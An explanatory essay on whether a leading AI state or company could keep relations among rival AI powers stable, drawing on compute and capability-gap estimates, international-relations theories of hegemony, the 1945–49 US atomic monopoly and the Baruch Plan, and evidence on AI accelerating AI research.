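# How a dominant AI state or developer might keep relations among rival AI powers stable

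## Who could play this role, and what would count as stability?

A dominant AI power is a state or company with far more computing power, or far more capable AI systems, than any competitor. Such an actor might keep relations among rival AI powers stable by stopping each of them from gaining decisive power over everyone else. But an actor strong enough to do this may also be strong enough to dominate its rivals. A rival that expects to be dominated has reasons to race or to attack, which is what the dominant actor was trying to prevent.

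A *leading actor* is a state (a *leading power*) or company (a *leading developer*) with a clear lead in AI capability or computing power. In late 2026 the United States is the only leading power, and China is its main rival. The companies that come closest to being leading developers are also American. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, names Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as the largest sources of AI innovation.

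### Terms

*Compute* is the processing capacity, mostly specialised chips in data centres, that developers use to train and run AI models. The compute behind the most notable models has grown about fourfold a year since 2010, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which is why so much discussion of AI power is about chips. A *frontier model* is at or near the highest general capability reached so far. *Superintelligence* means AI far better than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, though since September 2026 US officials have also used the word for AI in general. Many leaders of the frontier laboratories expect models to keep improving predictably with scale. Segal writes that if they are right, superintelligence could arrive within three to five years. Other researchers are more sceptical.

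The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term *decisive strategic advantage* in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He meant one actor's technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination" (quoted by Mateusz in work at Convergence Analysis on the case for racing China). *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) uses a newer definition, under which the holder can get its way across all levers of power and can keep that position indefinitely. The second condition matters because a rival that expects to catch up in a few years has less to fear.

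Patell and Guest also note that the holder of any such lead would have to reduce the harm it expects from retaliation to below disastrous levels. This is hard to do against a rival with a *second-strike capability*, meaning nuclear forces that can survive an attack and still retaliate with devastating effect. Researchers disagree about whether an AI lead could ever make it possible.

### Two kinds of stability

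*Strategic stability* is a condition in which no rival gains by attacking first and none feels forced into a reckless race. The idea comes from nuclear strategy, and it can require the stronger side to give up an advantage. Patell and Guest note that at certain points in the Cold War, the United States designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than to be able to win a nuclear war against the Soviet Union.

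Relations between rival AI powers can be stable against attack but not against racing, or the reverse. Two states that can each retaliate after any attack have little to gain from striking, yet both may still rush unsafe AI systems into use for fear of falling behind. A state so far behind that it has given up racing has no reason to cut corners on safety, but it may conclude that it will only get weaker and should attack while it can. Strategists call this a *preventive attack*. A measure that slows a rival's AI programme can therefore calm the race while strengthening the motive for war, so it helps to ask which kind of stability a proposal would improve.

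Neither kind of stability requires justice or equality. Mateusz lists concentration of power as a danger of an AI race, separate from war and from losing control of the AI. Patell and Guest define *restraint* narrowly, as the leading power's decision not to threaten the survival of other states. A leading power could keep to that decision and still dictate terms of trade, write the rules for everyone else's AI and keep most of the gains. Such an order might be stable even if the states at the bottom should not accept it, but how long it lasts depends partly on whether they would.

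### Who has the compute

The United States leads China on every measure of AI compute, but the size of the lead depends heavily on what researchers measure. Segal describes the AI world as bipolar and puts the US share of global GPU cluster performance in May 2025 at about 75 percent and China's at 15 percent. (GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the most common AI chips.) These shares match those of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware and models. Federal Reserve staff (2026), using Epoch's data through July 2025, treated the Chinese figures as lower bounds because the data cover only verified systems and China's computing infrastructure is opaque.

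Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a more recent estimate, from October 2026, that uses customs records to work out where AI compute has gone since 2022. It includes the chips that China makes for itself. But a chip's location does not show who uses it, because companies rent computing capacity across borders. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) therefore estimates who owns the chips. Its Chinese total excludes smuggled chips and capacity that Chinese firms rent abroad.

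The Chinese share also depends on the unit used. Epoch AI usually counts in H100-equivalents, which its *AI Chip Owners* calculates by dividing a chip's peak speed by that of Nvidia's H100 and multiplying by the number of chips. This method ignores differences in memory and software. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* draws on the same ownership database but counts gigawatts of electric power, which gives more weight to inefficient chips, and the Chinese share comes out about twice as large.

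| Basis of the count | United States | China | US lead over China |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU clusters by location, May 2025 (Epoch AI) | about 75% | 15% | 5 to 1 |
| AI compute by destination since 2022 (Epoch AI) | 72% | about 10% | 7 to 1 |
| Chips by owner, end of 2025, in H100-equivalents (Epoch AI) | over 70% (five firms alone) | just over 5% | about 14 to 1 |
| Chips by owner, in gigawatts (Europe 2031) | – | about 11% | – |

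Smuggling accounts for some of the spread. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all Chinese compute, and including it would raise the 5 percent in the table to roughly 8. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts US computing power at about 16 times China's, which is close to the ownership count and far above the ratio in Segal's figures.

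These are shares of a stock that is growing very fast. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts global AI compute at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI expects Nvidia alone to produce 23 million in 2026, more than that entire stock, and Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to produce about 880,000. If chip production stays about this lopsided, China's share will fall unless it gets more foreign chips.

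Much of the AI chip supply chain lies outside the United States. Nvidia is American and accounts for over 60 percent of the world's AI compute, but Stanford HAI finds that one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. The Dutch company ASML alone sells the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. US export rules restrict sales of advanced machines to China, and Epoch AI thinks Chinese-made replacements are unlikely before the end of the decade. The leading power therefore controls chips partly through its influence over its partners. Some of these partners are *middle powers*, states that lack a leading frontier developer but have money, chips, energy, talent or alliances that matter. Segal includes the European Union, the Gulf States, India, Japan and South Korea in this group.

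A country's share of the world's AI compute does not belong to its government either. Google holds about a quarter of the world total, by Epoch AI's estimate, while OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of their compute from cloud companies. Epoch AI adds that much of the total is used outside the top laboratories. The US government cannot simply direct these firms. Segal recounts that when Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over surveillance and autonomous weapons, the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk while US forces were using its model in operations in Iran. In China, he says, the Communist Party is clearly in command.

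Rivals may not distinguish between a leading developer and its government. Patell and Guest cite research on Chinese military writers who saw the achievements of Google DeepMind, which built the superhuman Go program AlphaGo, as an extension of American state power. A US company with a long lead could alarm Beijing as much as a government project would.

### How far behind the others are

The gap in capability is much narrower than the gap in hardware. The usual measure is how long ago the frontier was at the level of a rival's best model. In May 2026, Epoch AI applied this measure to *open-weight* models, whose parameters anyone can download, and found that since January the best of them had trailed the best closed models by four months on average. The strongest open-weight models of 2026 have come from Chinese firms, so this lag is a rough proxy for how far Chinese models trail the frontier.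 The proxy is imperfect because Alibaba keeps some strong models closed and Google publishes some small open ones.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar lag in cyber skills, which matter more for conflict than most benchmarks do. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, it tested two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on 70 short tasks and on longer simulated attacks on networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched American models released four months earlier. In a 32-step attack on a mock corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model nearly seven months older. The gap had shrunk from the six to ten months AISI measured through most of 2025.

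That trend may not have lasted. AISI cautioned that its result did not predict whether open models would reproduce the large jumps of April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 appeared. A joint British and American government evaluation later found Kimi K3, from the Chinese firm Moonshot, well behind the leading US models at offensive cyber tasks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. In October Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the cyber lag at six to seven months. The tests differ, so inferring a trend from them is risky.

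Supporters of either government can cite a figure for the US-China AI gap that favours their side. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published in the state-owned China Daily, puts the performance gap at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the lag could grow to nine months. These figures are less contradictory than they look, because a gap of a few percent on a benchmark can correspond to several months of development. Epoch's four-month lag, for example, amounted to 8 points on an index where the top models then scored just under 160, a difference of about 5 percent.

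The estimates err in both directions. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models, which is almost twice as large on private benchmarks. It also noted that Chinese models may perform worse when tested through third-party hosting services, which would inflate the measured gap. Interconnects, a newsletter on language models, objects that the standard comparisons run models in a simple common setup instead of with the software tools they were trained to use. Comparisons of released models also leave out any models that a laboratory keeps for its own use.

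The best estimate of the US lead over China is still about half a year. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China six to seven months behind. It attributes the small gap, despite the large US lead in hardware, to the help Chinese laboratories get from the US: they train on the outputs of US models, adopt methods that US firms have already proved and use American chips. ChinaTalk estimates that without this help they would be 13 to 14 months behind. If this is right, the leading power's margin depends on how much leaks out of its laboratories as well as on how many chips it owns.

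Nobody seems to know how large a lead would be enough. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian recalls asking people in Washington who wanted a bigger lead how far ahead was far enough. None had a clear answer, and she suspects the implicit one is "the larger, the better". A leading power that thinks this way would never consider its lead large enough to risk reassuring anyone.

### What the role requires

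A leading actor would have to see what its rivals are doing, be able to stop it, and convince them when it promises restraint.

Monitoring rivals' compute is already hard. Satellites can spot large data centres, and Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates from satellite images, company disclosures and chip data that one Huawei site in Inner Mongolia holds about 81,000 H100-equivalents. But a satellite cannot show what the chips are computing. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses compute unless something like a "know your customer" scheme collects the information. The wide range of the smuggling estimates also suggests that a lot goes unnoticed.

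The United States has real power to limit how much advanced hardware China can add, but much less power over what China already has. It cannot recall an open-weight model that people have downloaded. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three leading American frontier companies with a changing group of dozens of strong Chinese firms, so crippling one laboratory would leave many others at work. A leading developer has even fewer ways to stop rivals. It can refuse to sell access to its models, but it cannot impose export controls or use military force.

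The promise of restraint faces what political scientists call a *commitment problem*, in which a bargain fails because one side will later have both the power and the motive to break it. Patell and Guest describe two ways powerful AI makes this worse. A state's conduct today is weak evidence of what it would do once nobody could resist it, and a penalty that looks heavy now might look trivial to a country that AI had made vastly richer. Leaders also leave office or change their aims. An aggressive government could make the same promises as a peaceful one, then break them once it had the advantage. Better surveillance of rivals and more power to stop them would make the promise even harder to believe.

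The problem eases if rivals are unsure that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is about to get one, or that it would use one to destroy them. Patell and Guest think such doubts are realistic. An *assurance* is a promise not to harm a party that complies, backed by a sacrifice or a binding commitment. If rivals have these doubts, an imperfect assurance is enough as long as it keeps a frightened government from deciding that war is safer.

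The proposed means rely on these abilities to different degrees. Chip controls would keep rivals behind by denying them hardware. Threats to sabotage any bid for AI dominance, as in the scheme called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), would deter rivals from attempting one. Verified limits would hold every side to ceilings that the others could check, ideally in time to catch a *breakout*, in which one side quickly exceeds the limits before anyone can respond. Shared access or ownership would offer rivals some of the benefits or control in return for restraint. Under company restraint, leading developers would slow down or hold back their most dangerous systems without waiting for a government to require it.

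## What happens when one state is far ahead of its rivals?

Political scientists have argued for decades about whether one dominant state makes the world more peaceful. Most of them measured overall power, combining armies, economies and populations, and few considered a lead in a single technology. The debate is still relevant to AI because it concerns what a rival does when it is far behind and what changes as it catches up. The best historical comparison is the American monopoly on the atomic bomb from 1945 to 1949.

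### Theories of dominance

The economist Charles Kindleberger gave the classic argument for dominance in *The World in Depression* (1973). He thought the slump of the 1930s was so long and deep because no country steadied the world economy. To do that, a country has to keep its markets open to other countries' unsold goods, keep lending abroad in bad years and rescue banks in a panic. Britain had played this role before the First World War but could no longer afford it, and the United States had the money but was unwilling to take over. Since every country benefits whether or not it pays, small countries have little reason to share the cost. Political scientists call this idea *hegemonic stability theory*, a hegemon being a state strong enough to lead the rest.

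Kindleberger wrote about trade and finance. Robert Gilpin applied similar reasoning to war in *War and Change in World Politics* (1981). In his account, the winner of a great war writes the rules of the international order, largely in its own interest, and weaker states accept them because they would lose more than they gained by challenging them. Over the years, keeping order gets more expensive, and the leader's technology spreads to other countries, some of which grow faster. Eventually the rules favour a state that no longer has the power to defend them. Gilpin found that a major war had usually resolved this mismatch. Either side might start the war, since a declining leader is tempted to attack while it can still win.

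Wohlforth (1999), in *The Stability of a Unipolar World*, argued that a large enough lead makes a challenge pointless. A *unipolar* world has only one great power. He thought the United States had become so strong after the Soviet collapse that no state could sensibly adopt a policy that depended on beating it. Weaker states could *balance* against the leader, by arming or forming alliances, or *bandwagon* by siding with it. Wohlforth expected them to bandwagon for as long as balancing was too burdensome. Geography also made balancing less likely, because the great coalitions of the past had formed against land powers such as Napoleon's France, whose army could march into neighboring countries, while the United States has an ocean on either side. He thought the main threat to this order was that the United States would stop taking part in it.

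Kenneth Waltz, the most influential theorist of balancing, argued in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that states tend to balance against the strongest power, since no world government will protect them from it. After the Cold War he predicted that new great powers would soon rise to check the United States. He thought good behaviour by the leader would not prevent this, because weaker states would still worry about how it might behave later. Waltz and Wohlforth therefore disagree about whether weaker states fear the leader enough to resist it despite the difficulty. In AI, that difficulty depends on how hard it is to catch up. Chinese laboratories have stayed about half a year behind with far less hardware, so by Wohlforth's own reasoning, the leader's advantage should not discourage rivals from challenging it.

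In *World Politics* (1958), A. F. K. Organski set out *power transition theory*, which holds that war becomes likely when a challenger is nearly as powerful as the dominant state and dislikes the existing order. When the gap is wide, the challenger knows it cannot win a war, and the dominant state does not need one. Organski therefore considered an even balance of power dangerous, whereas many earlier writers had thought it safe. The United States overtook Britain without a war between them, and the usual explanation is that it had few objections to the order Britain had built. A leading power could therefore try to prevent war by making its rival more content, as well as by keeping it weak.

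Monteiro argues in *Unrest Assured* (2011) that having only one great power rules out war between great powers but does not make the world peaceful. He found that the United States was at war in 13 of the 22 years after the Cold War ended, or 59 percent. He compared this with earlier periods by counting each year of each great power's existence separately. Great powers spent 18 percent of these years at war between 1816 and 1945, when there were several of them, and 16 percent between 1946 and 1989, when there were two.

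This count is less damning than it looks, because the war in Afghanistan accounts for 11 of the 13 years. The result also depends on the choice of denominator. Per calendar year, wars involving great powers were most frequent when there were several such powers, with 33 wars in the 130 years to 1945, or about one every four years. The United States fought four in the 22 years after the Cold War, or one every five and a half years. The Cold War was the calmest period, with three in 44 years. Monteiro's figures do support the narrower claim that the dominant state spends a lot of time fighting. Even if the United States had accounted for all 14 of the years that great powers spent at war during the Cold War, it would have been at war for only 32 percent of that period.

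Monteiro argues that unipolarity can lead to war because weak states lose their protectors. During the Cold War, a small state that one superpower threatened could turn to the other, and the risk of a clash between the two made both more careful. In a unipolar world, a small state has nobody to turn to. Since it cannot be sure what the leader intends, it may arm itself or test how much the leader will tolerate, and the leader may go to war to stop it. This can happen even if the leader only wants to preserve the status quo. Terhalle (2011), in *Is Unipolarity Peaceful?*, replies that unipolarity is more peaceful than theorists predict and that Monteiro overlooks how domestic politics affects which states the leader attacks. Monteiro acknowledges that the unipolar era is too short to test his theory.

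He means wars with *minor powers*, states that cannot deter the dominant one. He does not count China or any other nuclear-armed state as a minor power, because such a state has a plausible chance of avoiding defeat in an all-out defensive war. If an AI lead ever made nuclear deterrents unreliable, China would join the minor powers, the states that the dominant power fights.

In his later book *Theory of Unipolar Politics*, Monteiro advises the United States to stay militarily engaged while accommodating the economic growth of rivals such as China. This advice is hard to apply to AI because the same chips and models serve both the economy and the armed forces.

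The theories give these predictions for a wide lead, a narrowing one and parity:

| Theory | Wide lead | Narrowing lead | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hegemonic stability (Kindleberger, Gilpin) | Order, if the leader is willing to pay for it | Order gets harder to afford; Gilpin sees a growing risk of major war | No state can supply order alone |
| Unipolar peace (Wohlforth) | Peace, if the leader stays engaged | Peace until a challenge looks affordable | Rivalry for leadership returns |
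| Balancing (Waltz) | Others build up their strength | The balance recovers | Lasting, especially with only two great powers |
| Power transition (Organski) | Peace | Danger grows if the challenger is dissatisfied | Greatest danger of war |
| Unipolar conflict (Monteiro) | No great-power war, but frequent wars with weak states | Outside the theory, which assumes a lasting lead | No longer unipolar |

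### The atomic monopoly

Monteiro does not count 1945 to 1949 as unipolar, because the Soviet Union had stronger conventional forces in Europe and Asia. That makes the period a closer match for AI today. The United States alone had a new weapon, the atomic bomb, but the Soviet Union could defend itself with conventional forces, much as China can now defend itself with nuclear weapons. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) studies these years for lessons about AI. It relies mainly on American sources because historians have written much less about the Soviet side.

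The US atomic monopoly was much weaker than it appeared. The United States had about seven atomic bombs at the end of 1946, 13 at the end of 1947 and 50 in 1948. It passed 100 only in 1949, the year the monopoly ended. Secrecy hid these numbers from most of the US government, and President Truman was visibly shocked in 1947 when he learned how few bombs he had. In January 1946, military planners planned an attack on 17 Soviet cities that required 196 bombs, but none of the bases they intended to use had the equipment to load one.

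US officials were also wrong about how long the monopoly would last. In September 1944 the government's senior science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, warned that other countries could catch up within four years. General Leslie Groves, who ran the wartime bomb project, usually estimated 20 years, and Truman believed him. Zaidi and Dafoe describe how Groves used secrecy rules to silence scientists who disagreed. Groves was confident partly because of a plan to control the supply of uranium. By December 1945 he claimed that an Allied trust controlled 97 percent of the world's output, and he thought the Soviet Union lacked the technology to use its own low-grade ore quickly.

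Groves underestimated Soviet access to good ore and Soviet determination. After the bombing of Hiroshima, Stalin fully committed to building a bomb. Although the war had devastated the Soviet economy, its annual output was still about 14 times what the American project had cost. Soviet scientists had help from spies and from the Smyth Report, an official American account of the project that the Soviet secret police translated and printed in 30,000 copies. Groves had supported its publication because he thought it would be of little use to the Soviets. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima, which surprised most American intelligence officers and military planners.

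### The Baruch Plan

During its nuclear monopoly, the United States offered to give up its bombs. In December 1945 Stalin agreed to a United Nations commission on atomic energy, and a committee under Dean Acheson of the State Department and David Lilienthal, a former head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, began work on an American proposal. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer led the consultants who drafted most of the proposal.

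The Acheson-Lilienthal report of March 1946 proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and run every activity with military uses, arguing that inspections would not be enough. The authority would spread its plants across many countries, so that no state would have a decisive head start if the system broke down. States could still run civilian power stations on "denatured" fuel, which was treated so that it would not explode, but denaturing later turned out not to work as hoped. Enforcement relied on openness and cooperation rather than immediate punishment, according to a history from Los Alamos National Laboratory. The United States would hand over its bombs last, and the report set no date for the country to stop making them.

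Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the proposal, largely because Congress and conservatives trusted him. Baruch opened in June 1946 by telling the delegates that they had come to choose "between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams 2005). He had changed the proposal so that states that broke the rules would face swift punishment, possibly including atomic attack, and no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect them. His version also let private companies keep control of mining and refining.

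The order of the steps was the hardest part for the Soviet Union to accept. The process would begin with a survey of Soviet uranium and other atomic resources, while the United States would not yet have to reveal anything comparable. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, since the United States could learn what it wanted and then abandon the plan with little to lose. Truman's commerce secretary, Henry Wallace, made the same objection at the time, saying that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play, its uranium and the secrecy of its research, and that the United States was asking to see both before deciding whether to continue the game.

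The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, responded within days with a plan that reversed the order. All states would ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months of the treaty taking effect. Two UN committees would then oversee the exchange of scientific information and compliance with the treaty. Each state would punish violations under its own laws, and the Security Council veto would remain. The United States would have had to give up its bombs before anyone could be confident that the Soviet Union was not building its own. In December 1946 ten members of the commission voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan failed because no scheme could work without Soviet participation.

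Historians disagree about whether either side negotiated sincerely. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *The Baruch Plan*, a study from the period of the US-Soviet arms talks, calls the plan an early, serious attempt at control. Zaidi and Dafoe are more sceptical. They conclude that the American administration had given up hope by mid-1946 and kept negotiating for propaganda, and that the Soviet government also wanted propaganda, along with information about the bomb. Baruch's team preferred no agreement to a compromise because it expected the United States to remain dominant in atomic weapons for decades. The Acheson-Lilienthal report, however, seems to have been written in the sincere belief that its plan could work.

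Campaigners for AI agreements often cite the plan's failure. *Cold War to Code War*, by the advocacy group ControlAI, attributes it to states' reluctance to give up sovereignty. That was part of the reason, but Soviet leaders also feared that inspectors would locate their atomic plants, which the American air force could then destroy with atomic bombs. But without inspectors, the United States could not know whether the Soviet Union was cheating. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any monitoring scheme could have satisfied both governments.

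The size of the American lead made this problem worse. When disarmament happens in stages, the weaker side takes its risks early and has to trust the stronger side to disarm later. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that an agreement would have been easier to reach if the two countries had been equal in both nuclear and conventional power, because each could then have given up the same things at the same time. They also suggest that the Soviet Union might have agreed if it had been willing to accept a junior position in the world. Similarly, a leading AI power that wants a treaty can either offer real concessions early or look for a rival that is content to stay behind.

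### Why the United States did not attack

Many Americans and some Britons wanted to use the American atomic monopoly before it ended. The generals Henry Arnold, Carl Spaatz and Curtis LeMay argued for force. The military analyst George Eliot proposed an ultimatum that Moscow accept the Baruch Plan or have its atomic plants bombed. Even the philosopher Bertrand Russell, known for his pacifism, called on the United States to threaten war. One listener remembered him arguing in a speech that the United States should attack before the Soviet Union had the bomb, because a later war would be far more destructive.

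Moral objections had some effect. The historian Gentile writes that striking first offended a powerful American ideal, so leaders who favoured preventive war tended to be cryptic about it. The public was also tired of war and wanted the troops home.

The military case was weak too. Soviet atomic plants were scattered, and American planners did not know where many of them were. After demobilisation the Soviet army still had 175 divisions, while the Western powers had fewer than 800,000 soldiers in continental Europe. American planners expected a war to begin with the Soviet Union occupying much of Europe, perhaps for a year or more, and millions of people would have died. In May 1949 a committee reported to the Joint Chiefs of Staff that even an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union.

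American overconfidence may have helped to keep the peace. Officials who thought the US nuclear monopoly would last until the 1960s saw no reason to hurry, and some even opposed a programme to detect Soviet tests. Zaidi and Dafoe think that credible intelligence about Soviet progress could have provoked a war. This complicates proposals to stabilise AI competition through better monitoring, because a leading power may become more dangerous if it sees a rival catching up quickly, even if evidence of slow progress might calm it.

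Interest in preventive war grew after the American nuclear monopoly ended. *Newsweek* reported in February 1950 that members of Congress were beginning to discuss it openly. That August the secretary of the navy, Francis Matthews, publicly argued for war to secure peace, and the administration disowned his remarks. Marc Trachtenberg, in *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988–89), shows that such thinking was also widespread inside the government. Officials expected the American nuclear advantage to lose its value, and they argued over whether to exploit it before that happened or rebuild it. Trachtenberg found that American policy was cautious in 1950 and 1951, when leaders felt militarily unprepared, and became bolder as rearmament took effect over the next two years. President Eisenhower briefly considered a preventive strike in 1953, after the Soviet hydrogen bomb test.

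Organski expected the danger to come from a rising challenger. Here the state losing its lead talked about attacking, as Gilpin would have predicted. It did not attack, so the episode shows that a narrowing lead creates a temptation to attack, but not how often leaders give in to it.

### What the monopoly was worth

The bomb gave the United States little power to extract concessions. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, hoped to trade atomic information for a more liberal Soviet system, but had given up the idea by September 1945. James Byrnes, the secretary of state, first took a hard line, but moved towards international control after finding that the monopoly was not helping him negotiate with the Soviet government. Stalin blockaded West Berlin in 1948, while the United States was still the only country with atomic weapons.

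Later nuclear crises may follow the same pattern. The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) examines four of them, including the Cuban missile crisis and the Sino-Soviet border conflict of 1969, and disputes the common view that having more nuclear weapons gave a state leverage. In each crisis, at least one state could retaliate with nuclear weapons or had a protector that could, so these cases are weaker evidence about a true monopoly.

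The US nuclear monopoly may have deterred a Soviet attack on Western Europe. American planners relied on it to offset their small army. But the US military generally believed that the Soviet Union wanted to avoid a war, so the bomb's effect is hard to judge. The period also partly supports Kindleberger. The United States helped to set up new international financial institutions and paid for European recovery through the Marshall Plan, which strengthened its allies. But this order was limited to one bloc and did not restrain the Soviet weapons programme.

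The Soviet Union behaved much as Waltz would have expected. A wide American lead in nuclear weapons did not persuade Stalin that competition was pointless, and the evidence suggests that the use of the bomb made him try harder. Wohlforth could reply that the overall American lead was never wide enough, given the size of the Soviet army. If so, a lead in one technology would bring about the peace he describes only if it also overwhelmed the rival's other strengths. *The Long Unipolar Moment?* (2023), a published debate over American dominance, contains a related objection to his more recent work with Stephen Brooks. The objection is that a state needs enough "good enough" technology to influence events, and that China already makes so much of it that an American technological lead might not decide a war.

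The United States also made poor use of its lead. For four years no rival could threaten it with atomic weapons, but its leaders expected to have 20 years, so they felt little pressure to offer Stalin terms he might have accepted. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better terms would have changed the outcome, since Stalin wanted his own bomb regardless and opposed foreign inspectors on Soviet soil.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

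Governments paid for and owned nuclear technology in the 1940s, so an American president could offer to transfer the country's atomic plants to an international body. Private companies own the leading AI systems and most of the data centres, so a similar offer today would require their consent or a law that compels them. The companies also sell worldwide and compete with one another, and they would keep advancing AI whatever two governments agreed.

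Atomic energy had few civilian uses in 1946, so countries would have given up relatively little by accepting strict control. AI already has uses throughout the economy and could have many more. The American planners were counting on denaturing to separate peaceful uranium from the dangerous kind. AI has no such clean separation, since a model that finds software flaws for engineers to fix can also find them for an attacker. A rival would therefore see limits on its AI as limits on its prosperity, which gives it another reason to resist them.

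Followers can also copy AI much faster than they could copy the atomic bomb. The Soviet Union needed four years, a huge industrial effort and extensive espionage to reproduce the bomb. Chinese laboratories trail the leading American ones by only months, so an AI lead could disappear before negotiations begin. Hardware is harder to copy, and a leading power could try to control advanced chips as General Leslie Groves tried to control uranium. Groves's failure is a warning against relying on estimates of how long rivals will need to catch up. But chips may be easier to control than uranium, because ore exists in many places and only one company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips.

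Nobody can count AI capability the way planners could, in principle, count bombs. Few American officials knew the size of their own stockpile, but a single inventory was enough to reveal it. No single number captures AI capability, because measured ability varies with the test and with how much compute the owner spends running the model. Nuclear tests also leave radioactive traces that other countries can detect from far away, whereas a laboratory can make a comparable advance in AI without leaving any such trace and keep the model for its own use. Rivals would then have to guess the size of the leader's advantage, and a frightened government might overestimate it, just as American planners overestimated their own stockpile.

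Once a state has a second-strike nuclear capability, more warheads add little to its security, although the United States and the Soviet Union kept building far beyond that point and together had more than 10,000 weapons by 1959. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which further AI advances would similarly add little to a state's security. Without such a point, even a leader that wanted to stop would have trouble judging when it had enough, and a follower would have trouble believing that catching up would ever make it safe.

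The great powers know much more about one another today than Washington and Moscow did in 1946, which should reduce errors like the one Groves made and could make agreement easier. But the danger from AI is less visible and more disputed than the danger from atomic bombs was then, when governments had just seen two cities destroyed and many people expected the bombs to kill millions in the next major war. Even that fear did not produce an agreement, so a leading AI power cannot count on fear alone to persuade its rivals to accept one.

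## Would a lead in AI give one state decisive power?

The American monopoly on the atomic bomb brought few concessions and ended after four years. Some researchers expect a lead in AI to be worth much more, because AI can do research, including research on AI. A state slightly ahead could use its AI systems to extend its lead, and might become strong enough to impose its will on everyone else.

### The argument for a decisive advantage

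Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, popularised the argument that a lead in AI could give one state decisive power in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that automated AI researchers could fit a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang compared a country with sole possession of superintelligence to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs. Patell and Guest cite both works for the claim that powerful AI might upset nuclear deterrence and give one country a decisive strategic advantage.

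The argument that a lead in AI would give one state decisive power has four steps, all of which must hold. First, AI takes over more and more of AI research and speeds it up. Second, the leader has the best AI, so its research speeds up the most and its lead grows. Third, it turns that lead into economic and military power. Fourth, it does all this before its rivals can catch up or stop it. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, adds that the size of the gap is what matters, so the United States would not become supreme by reaching superintelligence a week before China. He thinks the gap could become very large, because chip production and algorithms can both still improve by many orders of magnitude.

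In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), RAND analyst Karl Mueller sorts the powers that enthusiasts expect from AI into four groups: attacks that other states cannot defend against, a shield against nuclear weapons, explosive economic growth, and tools for manipulating politics in rival countries. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

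### Is AI speeding up its own development?

AI already helps with AI research, but it is less clear whether it helps enough to make progress keep accelerating. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models a loop in which better algorithms produce more capable AI, which then finds better algorithms. In the paper, an acceleration is *self-sustaining* if progress keeps getting faster even with a fixed number of human researchers and a fixed amount of compute. Automating all AI research would not guarantee this, because each new idea may be harder to find than the last.

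The Epoch Capabilities Index measures AI capability by combining many benchmarks into one score. Based on past data, tripling the efficiency of algorithms adds about seven points. Efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, which suggests that tripling efficiency takes three times the effort. For the loop to sustain itself, a seven-point gain would therefore have to triple research effort, which is an increase of about 15 percent per point.

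The actual figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers faster at all. In a more recent survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. If they are right, each point adds about 9 percent to productivity, so seven points would not quite double research effort. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It also measures only human work, and research needs other inputs too.

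Anthropic likewise concluded in July 2026 that Claude Opus 5 was "not close to substituting" for its research scientists and engineers, and that the model had not crossed its threshold for a dramatic acceleration caused by AI. Engineers can evidently feel several times faster at their own tasks even if the laboratory as a whole has not sped up by as much.

But the loop is getting stronger. The 9 percent is an average over more than a year, and recent models probably add more per point than earlier ones did. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison in which Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64 percent of the time, up from 50 percent for the Claude models of 2025. They also cite OpenAI's report that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI grew 100-fold in six months. Their estimate is rough, partly because laboratories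 do not publish how they divide their research spending. Cunningham and colleagues do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

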